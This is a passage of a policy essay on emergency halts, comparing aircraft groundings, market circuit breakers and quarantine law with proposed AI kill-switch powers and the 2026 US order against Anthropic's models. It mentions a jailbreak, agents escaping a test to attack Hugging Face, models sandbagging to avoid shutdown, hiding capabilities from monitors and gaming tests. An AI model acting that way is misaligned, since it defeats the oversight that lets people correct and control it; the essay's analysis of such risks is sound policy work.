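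There were good reasons to doubt that the directive would cut the risk of a second crash before July to 2.5%. Before the Lion Air crash, the MAX had been in service for 17 months, and the fleet had grown from nothing to about 240 aircraft. If it grew steadily, it had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years, with one crash. The fleet was about to fly more than that in the next seven months, so on its record a second crash before July was more likely than not. The true risk was probably lower, because one crash is weak evidence and pilots now knew about the fault. But the directive had to remove about 98% of the risk to bring it down to 2.5%.

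The FAA was confident in the directive because it assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The committee's staff considered that far too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, which he described as catastrophic. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Steve Dickson, who had since become head of the FAA, told Congress in December 2019 that the analysis had shown an "unacceptable level of risk" (Marco Eagle). He still defended the decision, because the agency had believed that its directive was enough for the time being (Aerospace America).

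On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the first crash.

The next day, China became the first country to ground the MAX, and Indonesia followed that afternoon (PaxEx.Aero, 2019). On 12 March, Singapore and then Australia closed their airspace to the aircraft (Fortune, 2019), and Britain and the European Union did the same later that day. *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) describes this as a break with convention, since other regulators had for decades followed the FAA's judgement on which aircraft were safe. India, Vietnam, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and others had acted by the morning of 13 March.

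The FAA still declined to ground the MAX. On the evening of 12 March its acting head said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no other regulator had given it data that would justify doing so. This was probably true, as the other regulators had no secret evidence. They wanted proof that the MAX was safe before it flew again, whereas the FAA wanted proof that it was unsafe before grounding it. For some of them a ban also caused little disruption. Only one airline, Fiji Airways, flew the MAX to New Zealand. But this can't explain China's decision, because Chinese airlines had more of the aircraft than those of any other country.

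The FAA got its proof on the morning of 13 March, when Boeing showed officials the overlaid flight paths of the two crashed aircraft and evidence from a part found at the crash site. Canada grounded the MAX that day because of new data, although its transport minister had earlier said he would happily fly on one (Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*). The United States followed at three in the afternoon. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were grounded, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

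The FAA cleared the MAX to carry passengers again 616 days after its grounding order. The Air Current puts the cost of the grounding at tens of billions of dollars. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told pilots that the software repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Even if that forecast had been right, the grounding could have lasted longer, because engineers found further defects during it that seemed unrelated to the crashes. Anyone who estimates *D* from the manufacturer's first forecast should probably repeat the calculation with a much larger number.

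### The DC-10

Forty years earlier, the FAA had grounded another American airliner, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, for only five weeks. On 25 May 1979 a DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. All 271 people on board and two on the ground died.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) describes how the FAA acted in stages. Three days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the pylons for cracks. It widened the inspections the next day, and on 4 June it ordered airlines to reinspect certain aircraft on which mechanics had removed and reinstalled an engine and pylon. Reports of cracks kept arriving, and on 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval that aircraft of that design need to carry passengers. This grounded all 138 DC-10s at eight American airlines, according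 to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year old lessons for Boeing*.

The FAA was responding to a lawsuit as well as to the cracks. It had at first opposed a general grounding, and an airline passengers' association had gone to court to force one. One judge deferred to the FAA, but another ordered the grounding, as Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* recounts. McDonnell Douglas called the FAA's eventual order "extreme and unwarranted" and complained that it covered every version of the DC-10, although the defects had appeared only on the shorter-range one.

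The FAA lifted the suspension after 37 days. The damage had come mainly from a maintenance shortcut in which mechanics removed and reinstalled the engine and pylon as one piece, sometimes with a forklift truck. The new rules therefore required a detailed inspection before each aircraft flew again, with some checks repeated every 100 flight hours, and barred from flight any aircraft whose engine and pylon had been installed as one piece. Most US operators planned to resume most or all of their DC-10 flights on 17 July (Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily Aviation History*).

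Cracks differ from one aircraft to the next, so inspectors could find the damaged DC-10s and release the rest. Inspecting individual MAX aircraft would not have made any of them safe, because MCAS was the same in every one. Copies of an AI model are like the MAX. If the fault is in the weights, every copy has it, and the halt lasts until somebody produces a repair or a reliable safeguard.

Waiting was also more useful after the Chicago crash than after the Lion Air crash. In the 12 days between the Chicago crash and the suspension, the FAA ran inexpensive inspections that could change its mind, and they did. Waiting was still a gamble, because aircraft that passed an early inspection could carry passengers until a later one found cracks. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA already knew that MCAS was involved. Nothing it was waiting for would have shown whether the directive worked, apart from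 another emergency in the air.

### Leaving it to a number

All of these groundings were *discretionary*, meaning that somebody looked at the evidence and decided. Officials with discretion can take account of things nobody foresaw, but they can also hesitate, and in a large organisation the right person may never see the evidence. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he wasn't familiar with the details of the December 2018 analysis. The committee never found out which senior officials had known of it. When the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method for such analyses, the agency declined to discuss this one with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

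An *automatic* trigger starts the halt when a measurement crosses a line. The best-known examples are the circuit breakers that American stock exchanges introduced after prices collapsed in October 1987. Under the current rules, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day, but a fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next trading day.

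The 7% breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors took fright at the COVID-19 pandemic. The index never reached the second threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the pauses had calmed the market and done no harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without it. Still, a pause doesn't need to achieve much when it lasts only 15 minutes, because *c* × *D* in the decision rule is tiny. It therefore makes sense to stop even when a real collapse is unlikely.

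China's experience with a stock-market circuit breaker was much worse. The breaker, introduced in January 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It reached both again on 7 January, hitting 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

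Chinese officials partly blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear that the market will close sell while they still can, and so push the price towards the threshold. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this possible effect in 1994, and later theoretical work supports it. The evidence from actual trading is mixed. A study of Taiwan's limits on the prices of individual shares found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, with only weak signs of this near the lower one. A similar study in Spain found no magnet effect. The effect is hard to measure because a price close to its limit is usually moving fast for some other reason.

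The spacing of the thresholds probably matters. After China's first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would shut sellers out for the day. In the United States, the second pause comes six points after the first and lasts only 15 minutes. A designer who wants to avoid a rush should therefore make the first halt short and set the next threshold well beyond it.

### A trigger for AI

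*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, proposes that governments prepare emergency powers for an AI crisis. The powers would take effect automatically under "specific, pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". They would let officials quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the operation of AI systems and contact other governments through channels prepared in advance. Courts would set limits, and strict transparency would discourage misuse.

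Under this plan, the trigger activates the powers, but officials still decide how to use them. That seems a sensible compromise. An unnecessary request for data does little harm, so the first threshold can be low, and the data may show whether a halt would help. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, someone would have to judge the risk before anything happened.

Wilkinson and colleagues don't give numbers for their triggers, and choosing them is most of the work. The stock-market thresholds work partly because anybody can look up the index. AI has no equivalent, because most systems run on private computers that authorities can't see into, and companies hold most of the information about failures. As a stopgap, the paper suggests that outsiders watch how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators monitor a market before they inspect a firm. Wilkinson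 and colleagues accept that this isn't enough. It would miss an agent running inside a company, for example, or a private copy of an open-weight model.

A trigger must also be hard to manipulate. Suppose the FAA had been required to ground any aircraft type with a forecast of more than ten fatal crashes. According to Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer, so this rule would have singled out the MAX in December 2018. But the forecast depended on the assumed share of pilots who would make a mistake. If somebody had successfully argued for one in 200 instead of one in 100, the forecast would have fallen to about eight, and the MAX would have kept flying. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests has similar freedom, because it can choose easier tests or give the model fewer tools. A capable model might also deliberately do badly if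 it could tell that a good score would lead to a shutdown.

Harm is harder to disguise than capability. A government could, for example, set the trigger at an outage of more than an hour in the payment networks of three countries at once. Banks would report the outage within minutes, and AI companies could not understate it. But this trigger would respond to any cause, including a faulty software update or a cut cable. It would also respond only after the damage had begun, which is a serious drawback if the danger doubles every few hours. A second trigger, a confirmed copy of a frontier model running outside its developer's control, would give more warning. However, the developer might be the only party able to confirm the copy and would have a strong incentive to delay. A legal duty to report a suspected escape within hours, with penalties for failing to do so, would help.

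Governments need to agree on such thresholds before a crisis, partly because they will argue about blame once it starts. Wilkinson and colleagues think that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 helped to prevent a coordinated response. A trigger based on outages doesn't depend on who caused them. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest agreeing on "red lines" in advance, so that a breach, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, would activate a prepared response even without a comprehensive treaty.

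Publishing the thresholds could also produce a magnet effect. As outages spread towards a threshold, companies might rush to finish large jobs, and some users might copy open weights to private machines before a halt. Keeping the thresholds secret would prevent the rush, but then nobody outside government could check that officials had followed the rule. A short first restriction, triggered well below the level at which a full halt becomes likely, would give people less reason to rush.

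## Who may order a halt

Officials need a law that lets them order a halt. Without one, they can only ask, and a company can refuse. Quarantine is the oldest power of this kind, and courts have had more than a century to work out its limits. No such law existed for AI in June 2026, when the US government used export rules to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Quarantine law

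In the United States, quarantine is mainly a state responsibility, under the states' general power to protect health and safety. The federal power comes from section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. It lets the health secretary make and enforce any regulations he or she judges necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The section lists examples, such as inspection, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures". In practice, the CDC does most of this work.

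Federal officials have less freedom when they detain people. They may do so only for diseases the president has listed in an executive order. To detain someone already inside the country, they must also reasonably believe the person is infected and is about to cross a state line or infect others who will. CDC rules from 2017 require a written order that explains the facts behind it. The agency must reconsider the order within 72 hours, after which the person can ask for a medical review.

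In 2021 the Supreme Court read "other measures" in section 361 narrowly. The CDC had used the section to ban evictions in areas with high levels of COVID-19, because evicted tenants might move in with others and spread the virus. The Court let a judgment against the ban take effect. It reasoned that the section's listed examples all act directly on the disease, by finding, isolating or destroying it, and that a ban on evictions was too far removed from that. A court can therefore block an agency in the middle of an emergency if the agency uses an old power to deal with a new danger that the power doesn't clearly cover.

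The Court had been more deferential in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and he declined to choose between rival medical opinions. But he allowed judges to step in if a measure had no real connection with the danger, or if it went "so far beyond what was reasonably required for the safety of the public" that it became oppressive. Lawyers call these two tests necessity and proportion.

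Judges may also look at whom an order leaves out. In 1900 San Francisco quarantined its Chinatown over suspected plague, drawing the boundary to include Chinese households but exclude some of their white neighbours. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* a federal court ended the quarantine. It found the boundary discriminatory and thought that confining thousands of people together was more likely to spread plague than to stop it. Companies have much weaker protection against unequal treatment than racial minorities do, but a court could still question the purpose of an order that stops one AI model and leaves an equally dangerous rival running.

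### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have *jailbroken* it, or found a way round the safeguards. Amodei published an essay on AI policy that same day. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

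The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can cover foreign nationals in the United States.

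Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities at scale, and all of them shared the same cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. The government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards (NDTV Profit, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, since a real hole in the safeguards might give attackers nothing that they couldn't get from a rival's model. Only the extra harm that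 the halted model makes possible can justify a halt, and the government never publicly quantified that harm.

On 26 June the department let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, while the less powerful public version, which had more safeguards, stayed off. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to a letter that the Financial Times reported and Engadget quotes. Neither side described any technical changes.

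As a precedent, the order shows that a government can stop a closed frontier model within hours, worldwide, with a letter. Almost everything else about it is a poor model for a halt:

- Its scope did not match the danger. A jailbreak works for Americans too, so the order as written would have left many possible attackers with access. In effect, though, it cut off everyone, including the defenders.
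- Its legal basis was uncertain. In guidance from 2009, the Commerce Department had treated renting computing power to foreigners as a service, outside the export rules. It isn't obvious that answering a foreigner's question from an American data centre is an export either.
- The company received few reasons and, by its own account, no written evidence, so it had little to rebut.
- Appeal was difficult. The main export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims or argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but it negotiated instead.
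- Nobody outside the talks knew what would end the halt. Lutnick later posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he didn't say against what standard.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a similarly ill-fitting law about wartime trade, but Congress voted to support him within days. Congress held no such vote in June 2026, but the order still affected other companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it agreed to a similar government request to start with a small group of trusted partners, but warned that this "should not become the long-term default".

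### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the country's cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts strictly personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Read literally, the revenue test leaves out the newest models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have covered it in June 2026 unless officials counted all of Anthropic's models as one technology. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires him to update both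 definitions by rule every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down completely. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, but would not have to require them. The sponsors nevertheless say the Act would establish this graduated response.

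The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a *covered incident* has occurred. There are four kinds, and all of them must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (*red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses):

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
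- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission

Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, the June jailbreak and the attack on Hugging Face. The bill doesn't clearly cover either one. The jailbroken model did what its user asked and caused no known harm. The attack on Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's tests, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment,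 and that the agents had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that omission.

The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Without the weights, investigators can't examine the model and nobody can restart it. Officials then check compliance through audits, operating data or visits, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

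A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If he does not reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order costs up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty for defiance would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose only about 15% of its daily revenue and might decide to pay. The government could then ask a court to intervene. An odd provision excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company repairs the defect within 30 days of finding it. On its face, that would excuse a company whose kill switch failed when the government needed it.

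Companies have 15 days to report an incident. A danger that doubles every two days would become about 180 times as large in that time.

The bill contains nothing on how long an order lasts, what a company must show before it restarts, or who bears the losses. The 48 hours for reconsideration will usually run out before inspectors have found anything, and after 60 days the company has no formal way to ask for its model back. Each order also applies to only one company, so the Secretary would need a separate incident at every covered developer to halt the whole system. Even then, he would have no power over copies of open weights on private machines.

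### Other bills and powers

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a simpler bill. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. A company knows its own systems and can act without waiting for an order. However, it loses revenue during a halt, and it may be slow to admit that its model has caused an accident. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead.

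California's proposal of November 2026 is better than either federal bill on one point, because it would require officials to withdraw an order once the imminent danger had passed. Its fate depends partly on Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

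The European Union already has a power of this kind, though it covers only the European market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many different tasks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may negotiate first, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of issuing a request. The article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves much more discretion than Lieu's list of incidents.

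| Power | Who orders the stop | When | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | On national security grounds | In force; used in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer decides | Fast-track attempt failed |
| California's proposal | State officials | In an emergency, while the danger is imminent | Needs legislation |
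| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | In force; no known use |

Lieu wants his bill passed before the present Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, which might suit him, because Democrats won both chambers in November and he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. But President Trump would still have to sign it, and he has bristled at anything that might hinder the AI industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring likewise thinks that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

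### Who, what and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches although it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The essay appeared in October on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Lieu and Moran had offered partial answers in July, in their bill and their comments on it.

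The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* warns that the Trump administration would hold the switch. A president who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax might never use it in a real emergency, and any president might be tempted to use it against a company that had annoyed him. Lieu's office replies, in effect, that the government already has a switch. In June, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu wants clear authority and a proper process instead. That is a good reason to put a process in writing, but the bill leaves the export power untouched, so an administration that found the list of incidents inconvenient could send another letter under the export law.

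The disagreement over what a switch should turn off is partly about side effects. When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Most would not have to under the Kill Switch Act, because of its thresholds for computing power and revenue. But if their software runs on a covered model, it stops when the model does. Lieu and Moran's answer is to use the backup or earlier version, and the bill also requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary only has to weigh these two things when he writes the rules, so a hospital couldn't count on either.

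The thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million are clear enough. Unintended goals are harder to judge, because AI agents often pursue them in small ways. A coding agent that alters a test to pass it is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, but few people would want Homeland Security to shut it down for that. The sponsors rely on proportionality to prevent this, so in practice the Secretary would decide which incidents matter. Supporters think this is better than improvising. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two congressmen for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

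Some critics object to the switch itself, as in the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A switch that can stop a widely used model is a tempting target, because an attacker who gained control of it could cause a halt when it would do the most harm. But developers can already switch off their own closed models, so the law would add less to this danger than the title implies.

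### Asking a judge first

Anthropic objected to the June order, but in its statement on the day of the shutdown it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a bill the company had drafted by October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington could grant one. The department would have to show an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

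Truthout presents the 50-death threshold in Anthropic's bill as lax, and Lieu's threshold is only ten. But Anthropic's bill would let a judge act on a threat, while Lieu's threshold requires ten people to have already died, so Anthropic's bill might allow an earlier halt when a danger grows quickly. A more serious weakness of the bill is that AI companies might pay the salaries of the independent evaluators who would judge whether the conditions for a halt existed.

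Going to a judge need not take long, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before the other side can reply. Such an order normally expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, so the government has to return with better evidence. Like most cabinet secretaries, most judges would need technical help to assess a claim about a jailbreak.

On 30 November Amodei went further and proposed a power to block training inside the company as well as releases. His five rules for frontier developers include risk assessments before internal training or use, and mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the fifth rule would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards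 have not improved to match. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the halt as temporary.

Officials could act much earlier under this trigger than under either bill, because it requires neither an accident nor an imminent attack. They would have to measure capabilities and safeguards well enough to compare them, and could use the same measurements to tell when the halt could end. However, this is mainly a power to pause development.

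Amodei calls his proposal an early outline. Under it, companies that followed the rules would remain liable for any harm they caused, and states could set stricter rules. Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### What a sound order contains

Compensation gets the least attention in these debates, although it affects whether anyone reports a danger. A farmer who expects to be paid for slaughtered animals, for example, has a reason to call the vet. American law guarantees little compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them for the trees. Britain was more generous during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, paying farmers more than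 £1 billion for slaughtered animals.

An AI developer should not be compensated for a halt caused by its own carelessness. But its customers did nothing wrong, and a hospital that loses a system overnight may need money for extra staff the same week. Governments could pay essential users from a levy on developers, and compensate the developer only if a review found that the order to halt had no adequate basis.

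Before signing an order, an official could check it against six points:

1. *Authority.* The order names the law behind it, and that law plainly covers the thing it stops.
2. *Evidence.* It states in writing what officials think has happened or is about to happen, and how sure they are. If part of the evidence must stay secret, a judge and an independent expert see it.
3. *Scope.* It lists the models, companies and uses that must stop, and explains why any equally dangerous ones may continue.
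4. *Duration.* It expires on a stated date unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence, and it includes a restart condition that the company can actually test. The 72 hours of a federal quarantine order are probably too short for examining a model, but 14 days would be a reasonable first limit.
5. *Review.* Somebody outside the department that issued it examines it within days, while the halt continues.
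6. *Compensation.* It tells users what help they can claim and tells the developer what it will receive if the order turns out to be a mistake.

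## Stopping everything at once

Once a halt order is signed, the people who run the units have to carry it out. One of the fastest large halts was the closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers cleared the sky in a few hours.

### The closure of American airspace

The FAA began near New York and widened the halt as it learned more. A second hijacked airliner struck the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. Three minutes later, the FAA held all departures that would have passed through New York's airspace, according to Snopes' *Does This Video Show US Air Traffic on Sept. 11, 2001?*. About twenty minutes after that, it banned take-offs nationwide. A third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Within minutes Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, told controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport.

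About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, gives the FAA's later figure as 4,546, but the agency's head had told Congress that 4,873 were flying under instrument rules, not counting other flights. FlightGlobal reports that 2,100 airliners landed within two hours. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account based on FAA records, reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., two and a half hours after the order to land, but AIN reports that the last civilian flight landed at 2:07 p.m.

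Nearly 600 more flights were on their way across the Atlantic and Pacific. Canadian officials told those with enough fuel to turn back and found Canadian airports for the rest. Passing on these instructions took five minutes, according to Cader in *Four Days in September*, a booklet from Canada's transport department. About 270 flights turned back, and 224 landed in Canada with more than 33,000 passengers. Because any of these flights might have carried hijackers, officials tried to keep them away from the largest cities. Gander, a town of about 10,000, received 38 aircraft and 6,656 people. Many passengers in Canada waited on board for 16 hours or more while officials searched them and matched every bag to its owner.

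Medical, military and police flights could continue. The command centre gave each one its own radar code, based on details such as the aircraft, the route, the reason for the flight and the names of everyone on board.

On 12 September the FAA let diverted flights finish their journeys but kept almost all other flights grounded while airports introduced new security measures. The next day it listed 52 airports that had complied, and the list grew to at least 200 within three hours. Airlines could fly again from 11 a.m., and by 4:30 p.m. they had 250 aircraft in the air. The transport secretary also cleared private aircraft to fly that morning, but withdrew permission almost immediately because of concerns at the FBI and the CIA.

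### Why it worked

The FAA had a nearly complete list of the aircraft it wanted to stop, because controllers were following most of them on radar. It also had one chain of command. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) describes how a single command centre directed 17,500 controllers, whose instructions pilots follow every day. Finally, the aircraft had a safe state to go to, since a parked airliner can't hit a building. The FAA ordered crews to land, which every crew knew how to do, rather than simply to stop.

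The closure did not stop the attack. The hijackers of the fourth aircraft ignored instructions, and it crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after passengers fought back. But by the afternoon very few aircraft were flying, so any further hijacking would have been easy to see. Halting nearly everything makes violators easier to spot, even when they disobey the order.

AI does badly on all three counts. Nobody has a list of the systems in use. A developer knows its own servers and customers but may not know what those customers have built on its model. Nobody knows everyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model. The nearest equivalent of radar would be a register of chips. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because tracking it will only get harder.

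There is no single chain of command either. Each developer controls its own models, and cloud companies run copies for their own customers, so officials would have to contact them one by one. A legal duty to be able to shut models down, as in Lieu's bill, would give each company a way to stop the models it runs, but it wouldn't create a way to stop them all at once.

The safe state depends on what the system is doing. A chatbot is safe as soon as it is off, but switching off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records would leave them split between the old database and the new one. The agent first needs to complete or reverse its current step, save a record of its work, give up its access and tell a person where it stopped. An order might allow ten minutes for this. It also needs a separate instruction to cut off suspect systems immediately, because an agent that is attacking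 a power station should not be given ten minutes.

### The layers of a shutdown

An AI agent works in a loop. A program prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, sends the result back to the model and repeats. Officials or companies can break the loop at several points, but a break at any one of them leaves something else running.

| Layer | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
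| User access | New requests from customers | The model, the developer's own use of it, and possibly agents already at work |
| Model service | All answers from the model, so its agents stall at their next step | Programs that agents have already started, and copies that other companies host |
| Agents' permissions | Actions through the accounts and keys that the company cancels | The model, and any access that agents obtained elsewhere |
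| Computing power | Everything on the chips, including harmless work | Copies on other machines |
| Electricity | Everything in the area that has no backup supply | Sites with batteries or generators |

Cancelling permissions is the most selective measure, but it works only on access that somebody knows about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed logins to get into at least four public services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI could not have cut off that access by cancelling the keys it had issued.

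Halting a system at a lower layer is more thorough but does more harm to bystanders. A data centre that loses its chips or electricity stops serving every other customer, and may also stop running the older model that a hospital was going to use as a substitute. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects a big jump in severity once the response has to go beyond the first data centre. If switching off one building isn't enough, the system has probably spread to many, and officials would have to restrict whole networks or cloud regions.

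He also argues that shutdown mechanisms should fail safe, so that the AI system is disconnected if the switch itself breaks. This is sensible for an agent in a test, but in a hospital every fault in the switch would cause an outage, so it is tolerable only where a substitute can take over.

Barnett and colleagues think that, besides training and inference, authorities may need to restrict *post-training*, the further training that adapts a finished model. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the weights could remove the model's safeguards during the halt.

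A 2025 paper found no technical obstacle to controls that work on a whole data centre. It gave its lowest grade to controls that run as software or inside the chips, which had no working prototypes and were not fully defined. An authority could therefore probably shut down a whole data centre more easily than stop one dangerous job inside it and let the others continue.

Their appendix on emergencies adds several measures. Investigators would have to find the machines running a rogue system, for example by tracing its internet address. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms could check that their customers were real people, so that the system couldn't easily rent computers or hire help. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains should have their own circuit breakers in case AI failures spread through them. Barnett and colleagues think an AI confined to data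 centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down, but they aren't sure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

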